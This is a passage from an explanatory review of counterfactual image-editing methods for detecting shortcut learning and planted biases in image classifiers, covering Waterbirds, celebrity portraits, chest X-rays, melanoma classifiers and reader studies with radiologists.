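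The experiments covered three training methods. GroupDRO sorts the training images into groups, such as waterbirds photographed over land, and minimises the error in the worst-performing group. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a preliminary model and then gives extra weight to the images that model got wrong, so it needs no group labels for the training images. FLAC uses a separate classifier for the sensitive attribute, such as gender, and trains the main classifier to represent images with the same label similarly even when that attribute differs.

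The first task was Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds so that the background usually matches the type of bird. The second was recognizing blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the misleading attribute is being male. Cohen and colleagues measured relative change on 4,097 bird images and 1,024 portraits, balanced so that the misleading attribute did not predict the label. They calculated the AUC on images that reverse the usual pairing, such as blond men and women who are not blond, where a biased classifier should do badly.

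| Task | Training | Second classifier | Relative change | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Baseline | Water | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Waterbird | GroupDRO | Water | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Waterbird | JTT | Water | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Blond hair | Baseline for GroupDRO | Male | −0.052 | 0.91 |
| Blond hair | GroupDRO | Male | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Blond hair | Baseline for FLAC | Male | −0.081 | 0.77 |
| Blond hair | FLAC, middle setting | Male | −0.039 | 0.93 |
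| Blond hair | FLAC, strongest setting | Male | −0.051 | 0.92 |

On Waterbirds, relative change and AUC put the three models in the same order, though with only three models this would happen by chance one time in six. A classifier for land backgrounds gave values close in size to the water results but opposite in sign, with −0.36 for the baseline, −0.22 for GroupDRO and −0.43 for JTT. The JTT result is the most useful because it shows that relative change can rise after an attempted correction that has not worked.

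The portrait results are weaker. The baseline for FLAC had an AUC of only 0.77 on the reversed pairs, against 0.93 after correction, so it probably depended heavily on gender. Yet its relative change was −0.081, close to the value for two unrelated classifiers. A search for large values across hundreds of pairs of classifiers would have missed it. One possible reason is that the values are averages, in which a positive response on one face cancels a negative response on another. Another is that the edits mostly recoloured the hair and left the rest of the face unchanged.

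The differences between the FLAC versions are also small. The baseline and the middle setting differ by 0.042, with uncertainties of 0.016 and 0.009. If those are standard errors, this difference is about 2.3 times its own standard error. The middle and strongest settings are too close to rank. With GroupDRO, the value changed sign and roughly halved in size, which is an improvement only if the ideal value is zero.

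Relative change does not remove the need for labels. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that many correction methods are hard to use because they require group labels, which people often cannot supply by hand. They also found tuning unreliable when the validation data contain very few images from the rare groups. Counterfactual alignment avoids labelling every training image, but it still requires a second classifier for the suspected feature. For Waterbirds, Cohen and colleagues had to train the land and water classifiers themselves.

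### What the second classifier can miss

Cohen and colleagues describe two cases in which the second classifier is misleading. In one, it shares the base classifier's bias. Suppose a cow classifier gives low scores to pictures of beaches. Latent Shift might lower a picture's cow score by turning a farm into a beach. If a chicken classifier also gives low scores to beaches, its output falls too, and the relative change is positive. The feature the classifiers share is the beach, so anyone who trusted the label "chicken" would look for the wrong thing.

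In the other case, the second classifier misses the bias. The cow classifier relies only on whether there is a beach, and a badly trained beach classifier relies only on whether there is a cow. The edit removes the beach, but the beach classifier's output doesn't change, so the relative change is zero. Cohen and colleagues suggest training several classifiers for the same concept on different datasets and asking subject experts to look at the edited images.

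The Waterbirds experiment may have a mild form of this problem. The land and water classifiers learned from images in the same dataset, where bird type and background are correlated. If they learned to recognise water partly by the birds, some of the 0.25 that remained after GroupDRO could come from legitimate changes to the bird.

The face classifiers have a different weakness as evidence. They come from one network and differ only in the weights of the last layer, so every score is computed from the same internal features. An edit that disturbs those features can change several scores at once, even if a person would see no change in the eyebrows or nose. Two separately trained networks would be less likely to share such a sensitivity.

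However, shared features do not always produce alignment. The ordinary smiling classifier had a relative change of only 0.01 with the eyebrow classifier, although the two share everything but their last layer. The pixel search that covered the face with small swirls also changed the biased smiling score without changing the eyebrow score. The result for the planted eyebrow bias therefore probably depends on the eyebrows, but the shared layers could still inflate other values.

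The autoencoder was the weakest part of the Waterbirds test. Cohen and colleagues used a VQ-GAN trained on Open Images, a broad collection of photographs, and found that it had difficulty changing the features of birds. When they edited an image of a mallard against the GroupDRO classifier, the nostrils became smaller and the colours brighter. They suggest that the classifier associates large nostrils with waterbirds, because one family of seabirds has an enlarged salt gland at the base of the beak. But mallards do not belong to that family, and the autoencoder could have altered the nostrils by accident, since it reproduces birds poorly.

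*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out the same difficulty in medical images, where a change in the picture can come from the classifier, from the kinds of image the generative model tends to produce, or from the search procedure. Planting a bias helps to separate these sources, but only for features that the decoder can generate. An autoencoder trained on faces can generate many kinds of eyebrow, so a successful test with a planted eyebrow bias gives no reason to expect that an X-ray autoencoder would reveal a classifier's dependence on a small text marker.

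### Planted tags, backgrounds and hospitals

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) later compared four other counterfactual methods on a wider range of planted features. Like Latent Shift, these methods combine the classifier's gradient with a generative model, in this case a diffusion model, that is supposed to keep the edits realistic.

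They planted three kinds of bias in ResNet-18 classifiers:

- In celebrity portraits, a mark resembling a copyright tag appeared in the bottom right corner and was correlated with smiling.
- In a synthetic dataset called Square, the label depended on the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background was correlated with it. The background covers more pixels, and the classifier learned to use it.
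- In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

An edit could lower the score by exploiting a quirk of one particular network. To detect this, Bender and colleagues trained a copy of the classifier from different starting weights and checked whether each successful edit also changed the copy's prediction. They also measured how useful the edits were for repair. An automated judge that knew the correct answer reviewed them, and the classifier then trained again on the resulting data. The gain is the share of its errors that disappeared on test images without the planted correlation:

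gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before.

If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, half of the errors have gone and the gain is 50%.

| Planted feature | Method | Predictions flipped | Flips confirmed by the copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| Copyright tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Copyright tag | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
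| Copyright tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |
| Background brightness | ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Background brightness | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.3% |
| Background brightness | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | −3.3% |
| Background brightness | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Hospital | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| Hospital | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| Hospital | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
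| Hospital | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 22.0% |

DiME flipped 88.5% of the predictions on the portraits with the tag, but only about one in eight of those flips also worked on the copy. On Square, the classifier was known to rely on the background, yet none of DiME's successful edits counted as changing it. A method can therefore use a good image generator and change the prediction without revealing the reason for it.

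SCE, which did best in most comparisons, is Bender and colleagues' own method. It takes its gradient from a smoothed copy of the classifier so that the search doesn't get stuck on small bumps in the score. When they removed the smoothing on Square, the share of flipped predictions fell from 100% to 2%. When they removed the diffusion model instead, confirmed flips fell from 96.1% to 41.4% and the gain fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. Latent Shift has a decoder but no smoothing, and it uses only one gradient, so it might also get stuck on a classifier like this, though none of these studies tested it.

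The gains depend heavily on the set-up. In October 2026, Bender and colleagues reran Square with the background predicting the label in 98% of the training images and with four runs per method. DiME gained 69.1% and FastDiME 66.3%, compared with 9.3% and −3.3% the year before. SCE scored 90.6%, close to its earlier result, and ACE averaged 38.8% with a standard deviation just as large. Yet only 8.0% of DiME's attempts and 6.9% of FastDiME's produced a flip that passed the check against adversarial edits. These two methods may still have helped because the repair step discards unsuitable edits before retraining.

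The 2026 experiment also included a diffusion autoencoder that moves every image along a single fixed direction per classifier. On Square, it produced no valid counterfactuals and no gain. Latent Shift also moves along a straight line, but it computes a new direction for each image, so this result does not directly apply to it. Bender and colleagues' new gradient-free editor had a gain of 77.0%, lower than SCE's, but was more than 2,000 times faster.

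These tests are independent of Cohen and colleagues, but not of one another, because Bender is an author of SCE, both comparisons and the reproducibility study with Delzer. That study found the repair procedure used here to be the most consistently effective of the methods it compared.

### Chest X-rays with ten levels of bias

An experiment with a single planted bias can test whether a method detects a strong effect, but not whether the effect it measures grows with the bias. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), which introduced FastDiME, proposed testing this with three training sets in which a shortcut is increasingly correlated with the label. The edit reverses the shortcut without changing the label, so its effect on the prediction should be larger when the training set is more biased.

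In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) did this with ten levels of bias in a classifier for pleural effusion. The planted shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam. This shortcut is plausible because patients with severe effusions are less mobile and more often have their X-ray taken lying down, with the beam passing from front to back.

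Xing and colleagues changed the view in each X-ray and counted how often the effusion prediction changed. The rate rose from 11% with no planted bias to 47% at the highest level, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between bias and rate. The AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so an ordinary accuracy test on similarly biased data would not have exposed the shortcut. Training on additional X-rays with the view reversed reduced the dependence on view. In that comparison, the prediction changed in 59.3% of cases at the strongest bias without the extra images and in 11.5% with them.

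The edits are imperfect, which may explain the 11% at zero bias. After Xing and colleagues' generator changed the view, a separate effusion classifier gave the original effusion status in only 73% of cases. Some of the disagreements may be that classifier's mistakes, but in others the edit probably added or removed signs of fluid as well as changing the view. In those cases, a changed prediction would be correct rather than evidence of a shortcut.

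The generator in this experiment sets the view directly, without the effusion classifier's gradient, so someone has to suspect the view before testing it. Latent Shift can reveal a feature nobody had suspected, as long as the decoder can draw it. But a negative result is easier to interpret when the edit sets the feature directly. If the view has clearly changed and the prediction has not, the classifier probably does not depend on the view for that X-ray. When a Latent Shift edit leaves the view unchanged, the classifier may still depend on it, because other features may be easier to alter through the decoder.

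## Audits of existing classifiers

When nobody has planted a bias, there is no known answer to check an edit against. The edit suggests a feature that the classifier may use, but establishing whether it does takes further work.

### Face attributes

Cohen and colleagues audited the face classifiers from their planted-eyebrow experiment, which predict 40 attributes of celebrity portraits. For each attribute, they took 400 images, lowered the attribute's score with Latent Shift and recorded the average relative change in the other classifiers' scores. They compared these changes with two correlations, one between the classifiers' predictions and one between the training labels.

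Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but the relative change between the two classifiers was low, so Cohen and colleagues concluded that the classifiers did not use the correlation. Pointy noses and smiling had weak correlations but a high relative change, which they took to mean that the classifier had introduced the link itself.

A separate experiment in the same paper, on held-out images, gives average relative changes in both directions for several pairs.

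| Attributes A and B | Response of B when the edit lowers A | Response of A when the edit lowers B |
|---|---|---|
| Male, big nose | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Pointy nose, smiling | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Pointy nose, arched eyebrows | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Smiling, high cheekbones | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Attractive, heavy makeup | 1.04 | 0.12 |

These numbers make the contrast less clear. Relative to the edited score, making a face look less male lowered the big-nose score almost as much as editing a pointy nose lowered the smiling score. Both links nearly vanished in the other direction. The link between pointy noses and arched eyebrows, which Cohen and colleagues thought was probably spurious, also appears in only one direction here. The largest value suggests that the attractiveness classifier responds to makeup, or to something that the makeup classifier also detects.

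Averages also hide differences between images, so an auditor who relied on them would not know which faces to inspect. Cohen and colleagues examined two faces that the classifier had labelled pointy-nosed. In both, lowering the pointy-nose score raised the big-nose score, as expected, but also lowered the rosy-cheeks score, for which they saw no good reason. The smiling score fell for only one of the two faces.

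### Why correlation and shared features can come apart

Editing one person's picture can separate features that are correlated across people. Men in the dataset may tend to have bigger noses, so a classifier that uses only jaws will often agree with one that uses only noses. If an edit changes the jaw and leaves the nose alone, only the jaw classifier's score changes.

A linear approximation makes the difference exact. Let g_A and g_B be the latent gradients of two classifiers, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the latent numbers, which records how they vary together across images. Then

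covariance of the two scores across images = g_Aᵀ · Σ · g_B

relative change of B when the edit targets A = (g_A · g_B) / |g_A|²

The covariance depends on which features occur together in the dataset, through Σ. The relative change does not contain Σ.

In an invented example, classifier A scores images by the latent number z₁ and classifier B by z₂, and the two numbers have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. The classifiers' scores also have a correlation of 0.8, but the relative change is zero because the edit changes only z₁. Cohen and colleagues described this pattern for the attributes of being male and having a big nose.

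The reverse pattern occurs, for example, when A scores 2z₁ + z₂ and B scores 2z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated and z₂ has twice the spread of z₁. Across images, the shared response to z₁ and the opposite responses to z₂ cancel, so the correlation between the scores is zero. An edit against A moves z in proportion to (2, 1), which changes A by 5 units for every 3 units in B, a relative change of 0.6.

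The second case also shows why a strong link under editing is only a hypothesis. If z₂ is rescaled to have the same spread as z₁ and the decoder is adjusted to match, the relative change drops to zero, even though the images and classifiers stay the same. In the first case, a decoder with uncorrelated latent numbers of equal spread would raise the relative change from zero to 0.8. Cohen and colleagues used one autoencoder for all the faces, so their audit cannot separate what the classifiers share from what the decoder tends to change together.

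### From an edit to a claim about the classifier

Suppose an edit lowers a classifier's pneumonia score by 0.30 while clearing a patch of lung, shrinking the heart and fading a text marker. We then know that the edit as a whole lowers the score, but not whether the classifier relied on the marker. Three kinds of work can establish whether it did.

An auditor first isolates the feature by comparing many pairs of images to find what changes consistently, and in which direction. It helps if the reviewers don't know which image has the higher score, since they may otherwise notice only the changes they expect.

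The auditor then edits that feature alone. If erasing the marker lowers the score by 0.25, the marker accounts for most of the original fall. If it lowers the score by 0.01, the marker probably changed only because the decoder links it to something else. The auditor should preferably make this edit with a tool that doesn't use the classifier's gradient, because using the gradient could introduce other changes that lower the score.

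Finally, the auditor tests on real images whether the feature matters at the strength and in the settings in which it naturally occurs. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that combined editing and real-image testing. Researchers suspected that a skin-cancer classifier with European approval responded to gentian violet, the ink surgeons use to mark skin. They compared the classifier's output on photographs taken before and after they applied the ink to patients' skin. Both photographs showed the same lesion, and neither had been altered by a generative model.

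Researchers often cannot add or remove a feature on the patient, so they compare existing images with and without it. These comparisons showed that pneumothorax classifiers relied on chest drains, but they are weaker evidence than the ink experiment because patients with a drain may differ from other patients in other ways. Comparing only patients with the same disease status removes part of this problem.

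*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues against the common requirement that an audit use clinically plausible edits, because the audit is about the classifier and not the disease. That is right if the goal is to find what evidence would be enough to change the prediction. But a classifier might respond strongly to a pattern that never occurs in a real X-ray, and that response would do little to explain how the classifier reached its predictions on patients.

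### Five melanoma classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, May 2023) describes an audit that did more to confirm its findings than the face audit did. The journal version appeared that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

They examined five classifiers on the task of telling melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it:

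- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier whose later version received European approval
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller imitation of the winning entry in a 2020 competition

None performed satisfactorily on the one test set that was certain not to overlap with its training data.

DeGrave and colleagues adapted Progressive Exaggeration, the GAN-based method of Singla and colleagues. They trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections, one with 20,260 dermoscopic images (taken through a magnifying instrument) and one with 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They changed the training because the original method could alter features the classifier ignored if those features often appeared alongside ones it used.

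For every starting image, the generator made one version that each classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible artefacts. The final set had 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical starting images, giving 960 pairs across the five classifiers. An image qualified only if its edits worked for all five, so the results may not apply to images that were hard to edit.

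The dermatologists then judged the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they saw. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list, which the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs and could add to.

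Many of the features were medically sound. For every classifier, the most frequent difference was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. The classifiers rated darker lesions as more malignant, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type on which it had never been trained. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or to a larger number of colours. SIIM-ISIC responded most clearly to a blue-white veil, a known sign of melanoma.

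Other features lay in the skin around the lesion, and their effects often differed between classifiers. Hair usually made classifiers rate a dermoscopic image as more benign. Brown spots pushed some classifiers towards melanoma and others away from it. A pinker background lowered DeepDerm's score but raised Scanoma's. Brown spots could indicate sun damage, a risk factor for melanoma, but an overall pink tint more likely comes from the lighting or the camera.

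The audit also helped distinguish understandable mistakes from strange ones. Scanoma wrongly flagged a benign lesion partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team would have biopsied it too. It flagged another partly because the surrounding skin lacked a prominent net-like texture, which is not an established reason to suspect melanoma.

#### The colour test

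DeGrave and colleagues could test the pink tint directly, because software can shift an image's colour without a generator. They applied the shift to all 20,260 dermoscopic images and measured how each classifier's output changed. The outputs moved in the same directions as in the dermatologists' comparisons. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score.

This is good evidence that colour affects these classifiers. The test changes colour alone, starts from a large set of real photographs and imitates a change that cameras routinely make when they correct for lighting. It is slightly weaker than the ink experiment because it does not compare photographs of the same lesion under different lights. It also confirms the effect of only one feature, because the researchers had no reliable way to add, for example, an irregular pigment network without changing something else.

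In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference overall, and it always appeared in the malignant version. The classifiers may be responding to skin tone, lighting or both. The 2023 preprint presented the result as a possible reason why such classifiers perform worse on dark skin. In his thesis, DeGrave reports additional experiments that changed image brightness, but the conclusions depended on how he and his colleagues changed it, so the link to skin tone remains a hypothesis.

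How often a feature appears doesn't measure how much the classifier depends on it. The dermatologists usually agreed on a feature's direction but not on how often it appeared, and they may have missed subtle changes that greatly affect the score. DeGrave also notes in his thesis that the generators may have been less likely to change a lesion's size, so finding no size changes in the edited images would be weak evidence that size doesn't matter to the classifier.

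### Eye photographs and chest X-rays

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, wanted hypotheses about medicine as well as about classifiers. They audited eight prediction tasks:

- cataract, low haemoglobin and poorly controlled blood sugar, from photographs of the front of the eye
- sex, smoking and high blood pressure, from photographs of the retina
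- abnormality and race, from chest X-rays

Lang and colleagues retrained the classifiers using methods from earlier studies. According to Google Research's post of the same title, an auditor can use an existing classifier unchanged, although the generator still has to learn from it. Lang and colleagues intended to include only tasks with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but four of the eight fell below that, two of them at about 0.70. An explanation of a weak classifier may still be accurate, but it is less likely to reveal a reliable sign of disease.

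The generator was StylEx, which has separate controls for many aspects of an image. Lang and colleagues moved one control at a time and kept those that most often changed the prediction by more than 0.15. This comes closer to editing a single feature than Latent Shift, which changes every latent number at once, but one control can still alter several visible features. To remove unrealistic edits, the researchers discarded controls that raised the score on some images and lowered it on others. This could also remove a feature that the classifier uses differently in different images.

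A panel then discussed animations of the changes. It included engineers, social scientists and, depending on the type of image, an ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist. The clinicians described what changed, and the whole panel suggested why the change might help the classifier. Unlike the dermatologists in the melanoma audit, the panelists knew the task and the direction of the effect, so their expectations could have shaped their interpretations.

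Several features matched medical knowledge. Spoke-like opacities in the lens raised the cataract score, wider retinal veins raised the smoking score, and an enlarged left ventricle raised the abnormality score on chest X-rays. This agreement makes it more plausible that the method finds features the classifiers depend on, especially for cataract, where doctors can check for the opacities themselves.

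The panel suspected that others were spurious. Thicker eyeliner, for example, raised the score for low haemoglobin. The same edit also raised the classifier's prediction that the person was female, and low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the classifier may have used makeup as a clue to sex and age. Lang and colleagues could have tested this by photographing the same eyes with and without eyeliner, similar to the ink experiment, but they did not.

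Exposure affected the abnormality score on chest X-rays. The panel suggested that portable machines, which hospitals often use for sicker patients, produce films of more variable quality. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, which would have to be settled before testing this idea. Its results section links abnormality to darker, over-exposed films, but its abstract and discussion link it to under-exposure.

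For the race classifier, a higher collarbone position lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Collarbones sit higher on films from portable machines, and the panel expected Black patients to have more of these films because of higher hospitalisation rates, which would predict the opposite effect. The panel then considered that white patients might be over-represented among the portable films in this dataset, but called for further investigation. If the effect had gone the other way, the panel's first explanation would have seemed convincing without being any better tested.

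Lang and colleagues present all these interpretations as hypotheses for later studies, and they ran no follow-up tests on real images. They also proposed possible new signs of disease, such as paler eyelid margins in people with high blood sugar. Confirming such a sign would take one study to show that the classifier uses it and another to show that it is more common in patients with the disease.

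### An audit of chest X-ray models in 2025

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of work by choosing the feature in advance. They used a text-guided image generator to add it to normal chest X-rays and observed how four existing models responded. Two came from the TorchXRayVision software library, one trained on all the library's X-ray collections and the other only on NIH images. The other two, ELIXR-B and Ark+, were foundation models, which are large models trained for many uses.

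Each patient had one original X-ray and six edited versions, each with a different added finding. In every model, adding one finding changed the scores for all the others. If a model scored each finding separately, adding fluid around the lung, for example, should not raise its score for a hernia. Ark+ showed the smallest effect overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. These are changes in rank, so a large increase may reflect only a small rise in predicted probability.

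Cooke and colleagues concluded that the models use one disease as a shortcut to another, but their editor did not isolate the findings. Radiologists who examined the edited X-rays saw an unrequested enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) in 92% of the images with added oedema (fluid in the lung tissue) and in 35–50% of the images with each of the other findings. A model that raised its cardiomegaly score on those images may have been correct. The rise in hernia scores after adding oedema is better evidence of a shortcut, because the radiologists rarely saw medically unrelated findings that were not in the prompt. However, the researchers acknowledge that the editor could have made changes too subtle for radiologists to see.

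They then trained a new model on real NIH X-rays together with edited ones. On real test images from NIH and from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, its AUC was 3 to 19 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on the real NIH images. On outside data, AUC improved for five of six findings. Shortcuts may have reduced the accuracy of the model trained only on real images, but other explanations are possible. The edited images added many examples of disease, and the generator had been trained on MIMIC-CXR. The comparison also didn't test the four audited models, so it cannot confirm what they relied on.

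Cooke and colleagues checked whether the new model still used shortcuts by editing the test images with the same generator that had produced the training images. The model may have partly learned patterns specific to that generator. Xing and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments with planted view bias by using one generator to add training images and a separate one for the audit.

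## Studies with radiologists and other users

In the audits, experts studied many edited images to work out which features a classifier uses. A radiologist at work has the narrower task of deciding whether to believe a classifier that has flagged one X-ray. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues tested whether Latent Shift videos help with this decision, and especially whether they expose false positives, in which the classifier reports a finding the patient does not have.

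### The 2021 reader study

Two radiologists, one with 2 years of experience and one with 12, judged 240 predictions that the XRV-all classifier had made on NIH chest X-rays, 40 for each of six findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, effusion, lung opacity, mass and pneumothorax. All scored above the classifier's cut-off of 0.5, but half counted as false positives because the images were labeled negative for the finding.

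Each radiologist saw every prediction twice, once with three attribution maps (input gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) and once with the Latent Shift video and its latentshift-max heat map. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the prediction and whether the classifier was using the correct feature. With a perfect display, they would rate their confidence 5 for every true positive and 1 for every false positive.

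The table shows how much higher the confidence ratings were with the video than with the maps. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same study, gives the figures for mass and atelectasis. The last row can be calculated from the others because each finding contributed the same number of images.

| Findings | Change on true positives | Change on false positives |
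|---|---|---|
| All six | +0.15 ± 0.95 (p = 0.01) | +0.04 ± 1.06 (p = 0.57) |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis | +0.23 | −0.03 |
| Other four, on average | about +0.1 | about +0.1 |

A rise of 0.15 is small, equivalent to about one rating in seven going up by a point while the rest stayed the same.

There is only weak evidence that the video helped the radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones, which is the more important question. If the ± values are standard deviations and all 240 pairs of ratings in each column are independent, the change on false positives could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to +0.17. The video may therefore have raised confidence in wrong predictions as much as in right ones. The gap between the two columns, 0.11, is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

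That gap also comes entirely from mass and atelectasis. On the other four findings, the video made the radiologists slightly more confident both when the classifier was right and when it was wrong. The gap for mass, 0.40, is about 1.8 standard errors, assuming the ratings for mass varied as much as the rest. Mass and atelectasis stood out from the six findings only after the results were known, so chance could explain the gaps for both.

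### What the two readers noticed

The result for mass has a plausible explanation. XRV-all sometimes classified a port, a small chamber that surgeons implant under the skin for giving drugs, as a mass. In the video, the port shrank as the score fell, so a radiologist could see at once that the classifier was responding to a device, whereas a heat map would only have marked the location.

Both readers preferred the video. One called it more intuitive and the other wrote that it did much better than the gradient maps, although their ratings had moved by only a fraction of a point. The second reader found input gradients and guided backpropagation useful, but thought the pixels highlighted by integrated gradients were scattered "all over the place".

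Pneumothorax was the exception to their praise. The second reader was sure that the classifier sometimes predicted it just because the patient had a chest tube. Cohen and colleagues thought this likely, since the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung is barely visible at the classifier's resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. The overlap with expert outlines was also close to zero for this finding. The reader's suspicion is consistent with the comparisons of real X-rays, which found that other pneumothorax classifiers relied on chest tubes, but the reader study did not test it by editing or removing the tubes in the images.

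The first reader noticed that the changes often fell on the borders of an abnormality, or even in the opposite lung, and wondered whether the classifier interpreted images differently. A simpler explanation for the changes at the borders is that shrinking a heart or a mass mainly changes its edge. For cardiomegaly, a radiologist would also measure the heart's edge.

The same reader pointed to two images in which the classifier had correctly predicted a mass but seemed to miss some large masses. The decoder may instead have been unable to remove them, and neither reader could have determined from the video which was the cause.

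### Weaknesses of the design

The radiologists rated their confidence in the classifier but did not give diagnoses, so the study can't show whether the video would have made them more accurate. They also didn't rate any predictions without an explanation, so the maps and videos may both have raised or lowered their confidence compared with the prediction alone. A study of diagnosis would need to test radiologists with the prediction alone, with maps and with videos, and count how often they accepted a wrong prediction or rejected a right one.

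The Latent Shift screen showed both a video and its own heat map, so some of the effect may come from a smoother map rather than the video. The readers could also see which method they were using. One reader's initials, E.Z., match those of Evan Zucker, a Stanford radiologist and co-author of the paper. If he was that reader, half of the ratings came from someone with a stake in the result.

The labels are another source of error. The second reader did not count a resolved pneumothorax as positive, but an image of one might be labelled positive based on its radiology report. So some low ratings for "true positives" could be correct, as could some high ratings for "false positives". Cohen and colleagues had expected false positives to receive lower ratings. They acknowledged that some labels may be wrong but wrote that the results raised concerns about overconfidence.

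They drew a more favourable conclusion from the other question, about whether the classifier was looking at the correct feature. They took the ratings to suggest that the classifiers generally were, and on true positives higher ratings were associated with higher IoU. But the readers saw only XRV-all's predictions and judged whether the display matched what a radiologist would look at. The rating therefore measures plausibility and has the same weakness as IoU.

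### Radiology residents and a condition without an explanation

In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022) tested an extended version of Progressive Exaggeration that is also trained to preserve the patient's anatomy and devices such as pacemakers. The classifier was a DenseNet-121 with an AUC of 0.87 for cardiomegaly.

Twelve radiology residents each assessed six X-rays, two that the classifier scored high for cardiomegaly, two near the middle and two low. They gave their own diagnosis, then saw the classifier's decision without an explanation. They then saw the decision with each of three explanations, in random order: a heat map, a video from the new method, and a video from CycleGAN, a GAN that translates between healthy and diseased X-rays without using the classifier.

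The residents rated from 1 to 5 their agreement that they understood how the system had reached its assessment. The averages were 3.14 without an explanation, 3.31 with the heat map, 3.24 with CycleGAN and 3.72 with the new video. Only the difference between the new video and no explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.018). The study therefore supports showing a counterfactual video rather than no explanation, but it doesn't establish that the video is better than a heat map.

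Even this result warrants some caution. The condition without an explanation always came first, so the residents had already spent time looking at each X-ray when they rated the videos. The analysis also treats the 288 ratings as independent, although they came from 12 people looking at six images.

The residents chose the new video as the most helpful explanation in 57% of their answers. The paper's table gives 24%, but this looks like a mistake. If the figure is 57%, the four conditions' shares add up to 96%, and their average is exactly 24%.

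The residents' comments help explain their preference. Many found the heat map correct but incomplete, because it marked the inside of the heart but not its border or the width of the chest, which they needed to judge the heart's size. The new video showed the border moving. But in 17 answers, residents also reported changes in density, image contrast or other attributes unrelated to cardiomegaly. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned these as shortcuts. The generator could also have introduced them. Just as many comments on the CycleGAN videos mentioned such changes, although CycleGAN never uses the classifier.

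CycleGAN's results also show why a realistic image may be a poor explanation. The residents rated its images higher than the new method's for looking like real chest X-rays (4.55 against 4.24) and like the same patient (4.51 against 4.14). But some residents saw no change in its videos, and for cardiomegaly its edits strongly reversed the classifier's decision only 43% of the time, compared with 91% for the new method.

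### Finding a planted bias

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested participants' understanding of a classifier with questions that had known answers instead of relying on self-reports. The study used generated pictures of two imaginary animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, body colour and the shape of the blocks also correlated with the type of animal, while background colour and posture did not. Participants had to say which of these five attributes mattered to the classifier.

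Its network was exactly invertible, so any change to its internal features z could be turned back into an image. The classifier's raw score was a linear function of those features, f(x) = w·z + b, and moving z along w produced the counterfactual images. This is the same step as in Latent Shift, because the gradient of the score with respect to z is w. But here there is no reconstruction gap and the gradient's direction is constant, so the test is in this respect more favorable to counterfactual images than one using an X-ray autoencoder would be.

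A second group's only explanation was a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by the classifier's score. A third group saw automatically discovered "concepts", which are highlighted regions that the network treats alike. Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online, all with academic degrees, and trained them with three videos. They excluded those whose written answers showed serious misunderstandings, which left 192. The table gives the share of correct answers for the grid and the counterfactual images.

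| Attribute | Matters to the classifier? | Image grid | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Body colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background colour | No | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The average scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.441). Participants who saw concepts did far worse, with 32.2% correct, which is below chance.

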